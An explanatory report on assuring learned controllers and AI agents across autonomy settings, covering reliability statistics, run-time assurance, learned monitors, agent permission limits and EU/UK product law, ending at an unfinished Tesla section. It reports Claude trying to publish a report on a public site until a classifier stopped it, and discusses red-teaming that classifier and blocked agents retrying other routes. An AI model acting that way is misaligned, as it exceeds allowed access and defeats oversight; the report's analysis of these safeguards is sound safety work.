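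Other parts of IEC 61508 have been more lenient. According to Omron, an automation equipment maker, IEC 61508-2 accepts previous conditions that are "sufficiently close" to the new ones. Analog Devices adds that engineers must analyse the effect of any difference. This looser requirement is more practical for a reactor, where no two years are identical, but the assessor in Ladkin's story approved the sensor on the same kind of judgement.

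The standard's guidance also calls for a lot of experience. For SIL 2 in continuous operation, the figure is 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one unit. Analog Devices shows that this figure comes from applying the zero-failure rule to the strict end of the SIL 2 band. The rules may soon change. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects a new edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. In *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, Albania's standards body, DPS, lists the 2016 conditions among the documents that precede the new software part, which reached the final-draft stage in June 2026.

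### The classic limits

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why experience cannot support the most demanding claims. It considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure is then about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

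Fixing bugs as they are found still leaves the wait impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experiments in which testers removed bugs one by one from six programs. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed for a program to meet the reliability target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for some period, there is an even chance that it will run for the same period again before failing. For the reactor, six unit-years without failure would give an even chance of another six, but a 95 per cent chance of only about four more months. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

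How much these limits matter depends on the failure rate being claimed. Butler and Finelli call a rate below one in 10 million hours "ultrareliability" and consider it impossible to demonstrate by testing. One accident in 10,000 years is one in about 88 million hours, so a plant that relied on the optimiser alone to achieve that rate would need ultrareliability. But 0.5 hazardous setpoints a year is about one in 17,500 hours, a rate they class as moderate and a plant can realistically measure.

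### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Bayesian statistics comb​ines test results with a prior, which is how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior when there are few or no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the part of the prior they can justify and the method assumes the worst case for the rest.

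Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure, before any operation, that the optimiser makes at most 0.05 hazardous proposals a year. They want to be 95 per cent sure that it makes at most 0.5. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is exactly 0.05 and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above 0.5. After T clean years, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(−0.05T) ÷ e^(−0.5T) = 9 × e^(0.45T)

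These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, after about 1.7 years instead of six. If the engineers had started only 50 per cent sure, they would need about 6.5 years, slightly more than under the zero-failure rule. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible. But prior confidence helps much less with extreme targets. If the target were one accident in 10,000 years, the plant would still need about 8,300 years without an accident, even if the engineers started 90 per cent sure that the rate was ten times lower.

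The engineers also have to justify the 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should give the next project an (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of success. A vendor would need eight successful optimisers to reach 90 per cent, and would have to know that all eight had such low error rates.

In shadow operation, operators run the reactor as usual while the optimiser makes proposals that nobody carries out. These trials can safely include start-ups and other difficult conditions, and engineers can run a new version on old sensor logs overnight. However, engineers have to reconstruct the outcome of every proposal that differs from what the operators did. Shadow operation can support an estimate of the optimiser's error rate in the conditions that operators create, but it would not reveal the slow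 drift to 156°C, because the optimiser's setpoints never affect the reactor.

Simulation can reveal that drift, because each simulated setpoint changes the next state. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, and an optimiser that makes one decision a week is very slow. At 50 decisions a year, one accident in 10,000 years means one hazardous decision in 500,000. Supporting that rate requires 1.5 million decisions without a hazardous one. If each took a minute to simulate, a hundred computers would finish in about ten days.

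These results depend on the simulator being accurate. If it wrongly treats a condition as safe, and that condition occurs once in 1,000 decisions, all 1.5 million results could show no failures while the real reactor has a dangerous setpoint every 20 years. An optimiser trained on the same simulator may have learned to exploit the error. Simulation is therefore good for finding faults and comparing versions, but it can support a claim about the failure rate only to the extent that engineers have checked the simulator against the real reactor.

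Staged release provides evidence from unsupervised operation. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative prediction that the system will run without failure for a limited period. The reactor could start with narrow clamps and a trip reliable enough for the worst plausible error rate, and widen the clamps as failure-free experience accumulates. No approver blocks setpoints before their outcomes are seen, so operators can count hazardous setpoints by counting demands on the trip. But wider clamps change the operating profile, so experience from one stage does not fully cover the next.

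### What BMW did for Level 3

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks elsewhere. The paper uses the term "Approval Trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by road testing alone. BMW instead measured the parts of the system and used simulation to combine the results into an estimate of the overall risk.

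In one simplified example, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. A Bayesian estimate gives them failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 11 in a million. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many encounters as testing the sensors separately.

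The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only as a first step. If fog blinded two sensors together once in 10,000 encounters, the car would miss pedestrians about ten times as often as estimated. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case.

Their account also shows why experience with driver assistance does not transfer directly to Level 3. They suggest that one failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable for a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver, because a limiter keeps the steering gentle and the driver can correct it. Road tests can demonstrate that rate. At Level 3, safety cannot depend on the driver making such corrections, so a system with the same failure rate could be far too dangerous.

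The reactor's plant can divide up its claim in the same way. With approval off, its target requires at most 0.5 hazardous setpoints a year, a trip with a PFD of 0.002 and a relief valve with a PFD of 0.1. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 6 clean unit-years, 1,500 successful trip tests and 30 successful valve tests. Relying on the optimiser alone would take 30,000 unit-years. If the plant has 95 per cent confidence in each figure, it can have at least 85 per cent confidence in all three together. The tests must also match the demands that the optimiser will create, including sudden temperature rises.

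## Can a conventional protective layer carry the safety case?

The imaginary reactor's safety case still depends on its optimiser writing at most 0.5 hazardous setpoints a year, and the plant needs fresh evidence for that figure after every retraining. The plant could stop collecting this evidence if a simple, verified layer dealt with every hazardous setpoint in time, however often the optimiser wrote one. The SIL claim would then depend on the layer and would hold in every autonomy setting.

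Control engineers call this run-time assurance, and the idea is older than today's learned components. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex controller that performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

### Monitor, switch, fallback and recovery

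The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, one of several in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). On the distillation column, it would work like this:

1. A monitor reads the pressure from its own sensor.
2. When the pressure reaches a boundary, the switching logic takes control away from the optimiser.
3. A fallback controller, which engineers have verified, brings the column to a safe state. It can be much less profitable than the optimiser, and shutting off the steam may be enough.
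4. A recovery rule determines when the optimiser gets control back.

The simplest recovery rule returns control to the optimiser as soon as the pressure is back within the boundary. The optimiser may then push the pressure out again, and the constant switching wears out the valves. A latched system waits for a further condition, such as an operator's inspection, before returning control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fallback kept control permanently in the original Simplex design, and adds a way to retrain the learned controller and hand control back. A plant could use a latched system and restart the optimiser in the approval setting, so that someone has to look into the cause before the optimiser acts alone again.

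### Where should the switching boundary be?

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that are merely allowed from safe states, in which the fallback can still prevent an accident. If the brakes slow the car at a rate a, it can stop within a distance d only if its speed is at most √(2ad). With good brakes (8 m/s²), that limit is about 7 miles an hour at two feet from the wall. At 100 miles an hour, the fallback has to start braking about 125 metres from the wall.

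Suppose the column can stand 15 bar, its pressure can rise by 0.1 bar a second, and the rise continues for 20 seconds after the steam valve starts to close. If the monitor takes a reading every five seconds, the pressure can keep rising for up to 25 seconds after it crosses the boundary, so the boundary can be no higher than 15 − 25 × 0.1 = 12.5 bar. An unsupervised optimiser that can raise the pressure twice as fast needs a boundary of 10 bar. The plant can use 10 bar in every setting, or it can limit how fast the optimiser may add steam. That limit becomes part of the safety argument and needs the same verification as the boundary.

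The monitor can also simulate the fallback before accepting each setpoint. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace verifying the fallback controller in advance. If the fallback fails to find a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed. But engineers then have to verify the checking program and its model of the plant. For a column, that is probably harder than verifying a fixed pressure limit.

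### Can the plant ignore the optimiser's error rate?

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves when a safety case can rest on the gate between a learned component and the equipment. The component must be unable to bypass the gate, the gate's set of permitted actions must contain no unsafe ones, and engineers must have verified the fallback. An unsafe action can then take effect only if the gate wrongly permits it. This holds even if the component searches for the gate's mistakes, so the plant can retrain or replace the component without a new safety argument.

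A gate that tests proposals one at a time can fail this standard. If it wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe proposals, and its errors are independent, a component that keeps submitting unsafe proposals has a 40 per cent chance of getting one through within ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance within fifty. Wan and colleagues therefore want the gate to compute the permitted set from the plant's state before it receives any proposal, as a clamp already does.

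The gate also needs sensors that can distinguish safe conditions from dangerous ones. Let α be the chance that the gate permits a setpoint when it is dangerous, and β the chance that it refuses the same setpoint when it is safe. Let δ measure how well the sensors separate the two conditions, from 0 (identical readings) to 1 (always distinguishable). Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ is at least 1. Suppose two feedstocks give identical readings, but 152°C is safe for only one of them. A gate that permits 152°C for the safe feedstock 90 per cent of the time must also permit it for the dangerous one at least 90 per cent of the time. The plant must either permit only setpoints that are safe for both feedstocks or test the feedstock in a laboratory first.

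The reactor's trip must therefore meet four conditions to serve every autonomy setting. It must be independent of the optimiser, with its own sensor and valves. Engineers must be able to write down the envelope it enforces. It must be able to bring the reactor to a safe state from every state the envelope permits. And it must cope with the highest demand rate any setting can produce.

The last condition matters because the theorem treats the fallback's failure as a fixed risk, whereas a trip with a given PFD allows more accidents the more often it has to act. The worst possible optimiser would need the trip at every decision. The trip could then fail dangerously at most 1.1 times in 100 million hours, which is SIL 3. Adding an independent relief valve with a PFD of 0.1 makes the limit ten times looser, which is SIL 2, provided that staff stop the reactor whenever the valve opens. In both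 cases the safety case no longer depends on the figure of 0.5 hazardous setpoints a year, and a bad optimiser mainly reduces production and wears out valves.

A conventional protective layer can carry the safety case only for hazards described by the envelope it enforces. If an optimiser chose a setpoint that produced a toxic by-product at a normal temperature, a temperature trip would not activate, so the plant would need another safeguard or evidence about the optimiser itself.

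### When cutting the power is dangerous

The column is safe without power because a spring closes its steam valve. Most industrial machines are also safe without power, so an emergency stop can switch off their motors. But a walking humanoid robot falls over if its motors lose power, and it may land on a person.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap. The Siemens team built a conventional protective system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. If someone crosses the light curtain on the open side, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. The robot's own software then has to bring it to a balanced standstill.

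Existing methods can assess everything up to where the command leaves the safety controller. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machinery, two heavy-duty switches then cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid has balancing software instead of those switches. Nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for that software, so Ding and colleagues claim no SIL for the complete system.

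Stopping too abruptly can also tip the robot over, and a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step before it stops. The worst-case time from a broken beam to a standstill is about 1.1 seconds, most of which is the robot's stopping time. The standard formula for placing a light curtain assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so the curtain must be at least 1.76 metres from the hazard. That distance is longer than the shorter side of the workspace, and it does not allow for a robot walking towards the person.

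In 12 trials, the researchers interrupted communication in four ways, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are only enough evidence to put the probability of failure below about 22 per cent. The researchers recommend limiting how often the robot has to stop and how fast it walks, and using physical protection against falls.

Physical protection could make conventional methods usable again. If a fence keeps everyone farther away than the robot can fall, cutting the power damages only the robot and its surroundings, and the two switches are enough to support the safety claim. A humanoid might then be easier to certify for unsupervised work in a locked cell than for supervised work with a person standing beside it.

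A safe state that needs power does not always prevent certification. The reactor's trip turns on full cooling, which needs pumps, but engineers know how often pumps fail and can install spares. Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe place as a fallback. The obstacle for the humanoid is the lack of evidence that it will stay in its safe state.

### Limits for a software agent

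An agent that deletes data or sends messages has no temperature or pressure to monitor. The closest equivalents to a trip are limits that a system outside the model enforces regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

| Limit | What it can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which files, accounts and websites the agent can reach | Misuse of the access it has |
| Reversibility | Edits and deletions, if the earlier state is available | Anything that outsiders have already seen or acted on |
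| Spending limits | The money the agent can spend | Harm that costs nothing to cause |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees, and one can sometimes compensate for the lack of the other. In the agent system that *L3M* (2026) describes, nobody can undo a web request, but each permission names the sites that the agent may contact. In a case that Anthropic reports from its own offices, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier stopped the attempt, but a list of permitted sites could have done so without any need to detect the danger.

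Reversibility is harder to establish than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 tools that agents can use and puts 115 of them (21.5 per cent) in the least reversible class. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup cannot undo an email that the recipient has already read. Restoring a saved file can also erase a colleague's later work, as it did in the paper's tests.

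The classes are also partly a matter of opinion. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. An assessor could verify that a gate enforces the list, but would still have to decide whether the list is right.

A delay can make some actions reversible. A mail server could hold messages for ten minutes, and a database could keep deleted records for 30 days. But someone or something has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. In the unsupervised setting, the safety case cannot rely on a person to do that, so it should count a delay as protection only if an automatic check is likely to find the error in time.

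Spending limits are the easiest to write down, though they need to cap the total as well as the rate. An agent allowed to spend £1,000 in any five minutes can still spend £288,000 in a day. The bank or payment provider should enforce the limit across all the customer's agents, because ten agents with separate limits can spend ten times as much as one.

Some harm comes from a sequence of actions that are each acceptable on their own. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded runs to test a rule for such sequences. Once an agent has read data, it needs approval to contact any destination that is not on a list. The rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a rule based on whether an action reads or writes. It covers the 11 extra attacks only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The rule would also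 have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs. In the unsupervised setting, it would have to block those actions instead.

A conventional protective layer can support claims such as "the agent cannot reach the payroll database" or "it cannot spend more than £5,000". A claim that the agent deletes the right files would still need evidence about the model.

### Can the monitor itself be learned?

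Makers often use a learned monitor for hazards that nobody can describe in a rule. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a neural network that finds runways in images taken during landing. One applied written rules about the aircraft's position and attitude, one compared image properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and one looked for unusual activity inside the network.

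The network got 202 of every 1,000 images wrong. Together, the three monitors caught 97 of these errors and missed 105, but they also rejected 311 images the network had handled correctly. The network was wrong on nearly 18 per cent of the 592 remaining images, compared with 20 per cent without monitors. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

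The monitor inside the network did worst when the researchers damaged the images. With heavy noise, the network failed on 82 per cent of images, and this monitor caught only about one in seventeen of the failures. The noise had also affected the evidence the monitor used. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem with a safety filter that shares a camera or map with the planner it checks. On the noisy images, the monitor that compared image properties with the training data caught every failure, but only because it rejected every image.

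Two learned components can also make the same mistakes without sharing a sensor. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. AI coding agents from several companies wrote 48 programs to the same specification in three languages. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

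Redundancy still helped, since a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once in the million cases. A safety case that multiplied the failure probabilities would therefore have overestimated the benefit by a factor of several hundred. Better models may not solve this, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as their capability rises.

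The same problem affects the AI classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier at Anthropic's request, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 per cent. Even a rate like that would need careful interpretation, because a blocked agent often tries another route. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, the classifier missed 11 per cent of planted commands. If an agent tried three variants of such a command and the misses were independent, at least one would get through about 30 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the variants would resemble one another. Claude Code limits retries by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row, but in the unsupervised setting it would have to stop instead.

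A trained monitor can still be formally verified. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a learned function that marks safe states and that a program can verify. The proof covers one fixed fallback and a neural network's approximation of how the system moves, so engineers still have to show that the approximation is accurate. Other learned filters offer weaker guarantees. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes its filter's guarantee as soft rather than hard.

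### FAME: written rules for a learned component

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) propose a monitor that is not learned. With their method, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), engineers write rules in a precise logic about time and measured values, and a program turns them into a monitor. They tested it in a driving simulator on a neural network that detects pedestrians. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames.

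The network broke the rule in 31 of 100 scenarios made difficult by rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. Because these samples are small, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 21 per cent, and the false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent of drives.

In both missed cases, the network classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that error. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. The monitor can look up which objects are pedestrians in a simulator, but on a road it would need another way to identify them. If that method were reliable, the car could use it to detect pedestrians directly.

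The argument for certification uses the automotive integrity levels (ASIL), which run from A to D, with D the strictest. A learned component with an ASIL D task would be paired with a simpler monitor that meets, for example, ASIL B, and with a verified safe state. This assumes that the rules are complete, that every dangerous failure shows up in signals the monitor can read, and that the car can reach the safe state in time. It also assumes that the monitor is independent of the learned component, although it reads that component's own labels and confidence scores.

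In the ASIL B example, the learned component would also have to meet ASIL B, because under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, a monitor at ASIL B leaves the other half of an ASIL D requirement at ASIL B. For the learned component to need no ASIL, the monitor and the safe state would have to meet ASIL D themselves.

### What do false trips cost?

Suppose a monitor checks the reactor every hour and wrongly stops production once in 1,000 checks. It would cause almost nine false trips a year, compared with one real demand every two years. About 95 per cent of its trips would be false, which would soon give operators a reason to bypass it.

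The US Air Force faced this problem with a system that takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They designed it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained for a recovery, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

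Pilots can turn the protective layer off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. The layer therefore has its own customer setting, and a safety case that relies on the layer has to cover that setting too.

Users of AI agents disable safeguards for similar reasons. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses nearly every check or told the program to stop asking about certain commands. Anthropic offers a sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, but describes it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

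A plant can reduce false trips by adding a gentler limit that acts before the trip does. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change a command only as much as safety requires. If a setpoint is two degrees too high, such a filter lowers it by two degrees and production continues. The trip remains as a separate safeguard and seldom has to act.

How often operators bypass a trip can matter more than how reliably it works. If the reactor's trip has a PFD of 0.002 but operators bypass it for 1 per cent of the year, less than four days, its effective PFD is about 0.012, which is six times worse and only in the SIL 1 band. A trip with a PFD of 0.004 that nobody ever bypassed would fail a third as often when needed.

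## Who is responsible once the customer changes the setting?

Suppose a factory uses a setting the manufacturer provided to turn off approval on a robot arm that lifts castings, and the arm later injures someone. Under European product law, responsibility depends on how the change is classified. If it was intended use, the manufacturer is responsible for the design. If it was misuse that the manufacturer should have foreseen, both companies may be at fault. If it was a large enough modification, the factory legally becomes the arm's manufacturer and must certify it again.

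### Substantial modification of a machine

The 2006 Machinery Directive gave little guidance on which changes to a machine required a new CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, manufacturers and safety experts had to judge for themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, now defines a "substantial modification". A change counts only if it meets four conditions:

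1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs either a guard or protective device that requires changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A factory that made one would have to assess the risks, write the technical documentation and declare on its sole responsibility that the machine conforms. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

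If the arm's instructions describe the unsupervised setting and the manufacturer supplies the scanner that makes it safe, the manufacturer has planned the change. The factory therefore remains a user, though it has to follow the instructions. If a worker tapes over the scanner to avoid stoppages, that is probably foreseeable misuse, because people have long bypassed guards that slow them down. The Regulation requires manufacturers to design machines to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.

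An undocumented option is harder to classify. Suppose the manufacturer left a parameter in the service menu that skips confirmation, meant only for its own tests, and a customer's technician finds it. The manufacturer foresaw the parameter but not its use in production, so whether the change is substantial depends on the protection the arm now needs. If the arm needs a scanner connected to the safety controller, the factory has probably become the manufacturer. A plain fixed fence sends no signal to the controller, so if a fence would be enough, the factory has not become the manufacturer, even if the risk has risen just as much. Leaving out a required scanner would not help the factory, because the condition depends on what the machine needs, whether or not the factory installs it. The original manufacturer may also be at fault for leaving the parameter accessible.

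The definition does not specify when the manufacturer must have foreseen a change, which matters when a later update adds an option. If foresight at any time were enough, manufacturers could never substantially modify their own machines. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that the European Commission's general guide to product rules instead refers to the initial risk assessment. On that reading, an update is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it and the arm now needs a new scanner. The Regulation does not settle who has made the modification if the manufacturer sends the update but the factory turns the option on. The manufacturer is the better candidate, since it designed the new function and invited customers to use it.

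Dealers face a stricter rule than factories. An importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer by changing a machine in a way that "might" affect its compliance, even if the machine needs no new protective device. A dealer who used the hidden parameter before delivery could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties, even where a factory making the same change would not.

### Oversight, purpose and deployer duties in the AI Act

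The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has its own definition of a substantial modification. A change qualifies, whether or not it makes a new guard necessary, if it falls outside the provider's initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

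One of those technical requirements is human oversight. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, override it and stop it in a safe state. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Oversight must also suit "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a provider that offers three autonomy settings should work out suitable measures for each. Deployers must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, even in the unsupervised setting.

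Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and report to the provider. A deployer that selects a documented setting therefore remains a deployer. One that uses a hidden parameter to remove approval breaks the duty to follow the instructions, and may become the provider if the change affects compliance with the oversight requirement. If the provider adds the setting in an update, it must reassess the system unless the first assessment already covered the change.

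Schnurr is less certain about changes that customers make through a menu the vendor provides. For example, a personnel department might adjust the weights in a recruitment system and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The risk may change although nobody has touched the code or the training data, and Schnurr wants official guidance on whether this is a substantial modification. Changing an autonomy setting raises the same question. Schnurr also suggests periodic reassessment to catch small changes that add up. If a customer moved ten types of action to the unsupervised setting one at a time, no single change might look substantial.

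Changing the setting could determine whether a system is high-risk. Suppose a water company buys an AI system that recommends chlorine doses. Under the amended Act, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation. When operators must approve each dose, the vendor could argue that a bad recommendation endangers nobody because an operator makes the decision. That argument is weak if operators approve nearly everything, and it fails once the system controls the dosing pump directly.

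If the vendor sold the system for advice only and the water company connected it to the pump, the company has probably changed the intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. If the vendor's own materials describe closed-loop dosing, that use is part of the intended purpose and the vendor should have treated the system as high-risk from the start. Excluding that use in the terms of service may not protect the vendor. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, states that such an exclusion is insufficient if the provider's examples or general marketing promote the high-risk use.

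The rule on changed purpose rests on the assumption that somebody decides to change the purpose. Schnurr observes that the rule fits poorly when an agent takes on a high-risk task by itself while pursuing a broader goal. In the approval setting, a person at least has a chance to notice the new task before it begins.

### Machinery after the 2026 amendments

Most of this analysis no longer applies directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's articles now apply to high-risk AI in machines. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

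| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, for machines that go on the market from then on |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as water and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, and the deadline for the machinery delegated acts to apply |

Machines on the market before 20 January 2027 remain under the 2006 Directive, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). For about eighteen months after that date, new machines will come under the Machinery Regulation, but the additional AI requirements may not apply to them. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces a clause that lets manufacturers use AI Act standards to show conformity until machinery has its own standards.

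The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, instructions, logs, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list does not include the articles on changed purpose and deployer duties. A factory that turned off approval would therefore come under the Machinery Regulation's narrower definition of substantial modification and the EU's separate rules on employers and work equipment. The new requirements may not cover the robot arm's path planner, because they concern high-risk AI, and AI in a product is high-risk only if the product or safety component needs assessment by an outside body.

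Industry's main argument for the change was double regulation. The law firm Cooley explains that AI safety components in machinery could have faced separate duties under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* also raises competitiveness, citing a European Investment Bank report in which 62 per cent of EU firms named regulatory fragmentation and compliance as major barriers to investment and exports. That figure is not specific to AI in machines, so it is weak evidence for this change. Manufacturers had a stronger case for more time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI by October 2026.

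Trade unions object that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, that nobody knows how fully its protections will transfer, and that standards cannot create duties missing from the law.

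The Omnibus supports their point about duplication, because its recitals list three articles that let companies combine AI assessments with their existing risk and quality systems. Their description of a two-year limbo is less persuasive, since the AI Act's high-risk rules for products such as lifts and toys will not apply until August 2028 either. Machinery falls behind only if the Commission is late or the delegated acts are weaker. For autonomy settings, the missing deployer duties are a good reason to take the possibility of weaker acts seriously.

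### Approving vehicle functions one by one

Vehicle regulators avoid some of this uncertainty by approving particular functions. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle with named self-driving features. The authorisation covers where and when each feature may drive, how people turn it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over. The company designated as the "authorised self-driving entity" remains responsible for ensuring that the vehicle drives safely and legally.

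While such a feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. This immunity ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and the allotted time runs out. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A feature does not qualify as self-driving if its safety depends on someone watching the road, so a driver who uses a supervised feature keeps the ordinary legal responsibilities. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

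Britain's law on insurance for automated vehicles also addresses customers who change the software. An insurer normally pays when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident. But its policy may exclude injuries to the insured person that result directly from prohibited alterations they made or knew about, or from their failure to install an update they should have known was safety-critical.

The United Nations rules that Britain, the EU and many other countries use are more technical. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The driver must deliberately turn the system on, and the car records each activation, deactivation and request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request, the car must minimise the risk, for example by slowing to a stop. A broader regulation on automated driving systems, which UN negotiators put forward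 for adoption in 2026, adds a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, covers the case that the Machinery Regulation leaves unclear. Manufacturers must have a process for checking whether an update adds or enables a function that was absent or switched off when the vehicle was approved, so they could not avoid the check by installing a dormant feature and enabling it later. If the update affects the approval, they must go back to the authority before releasing it.

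### Tesla's rolling stops

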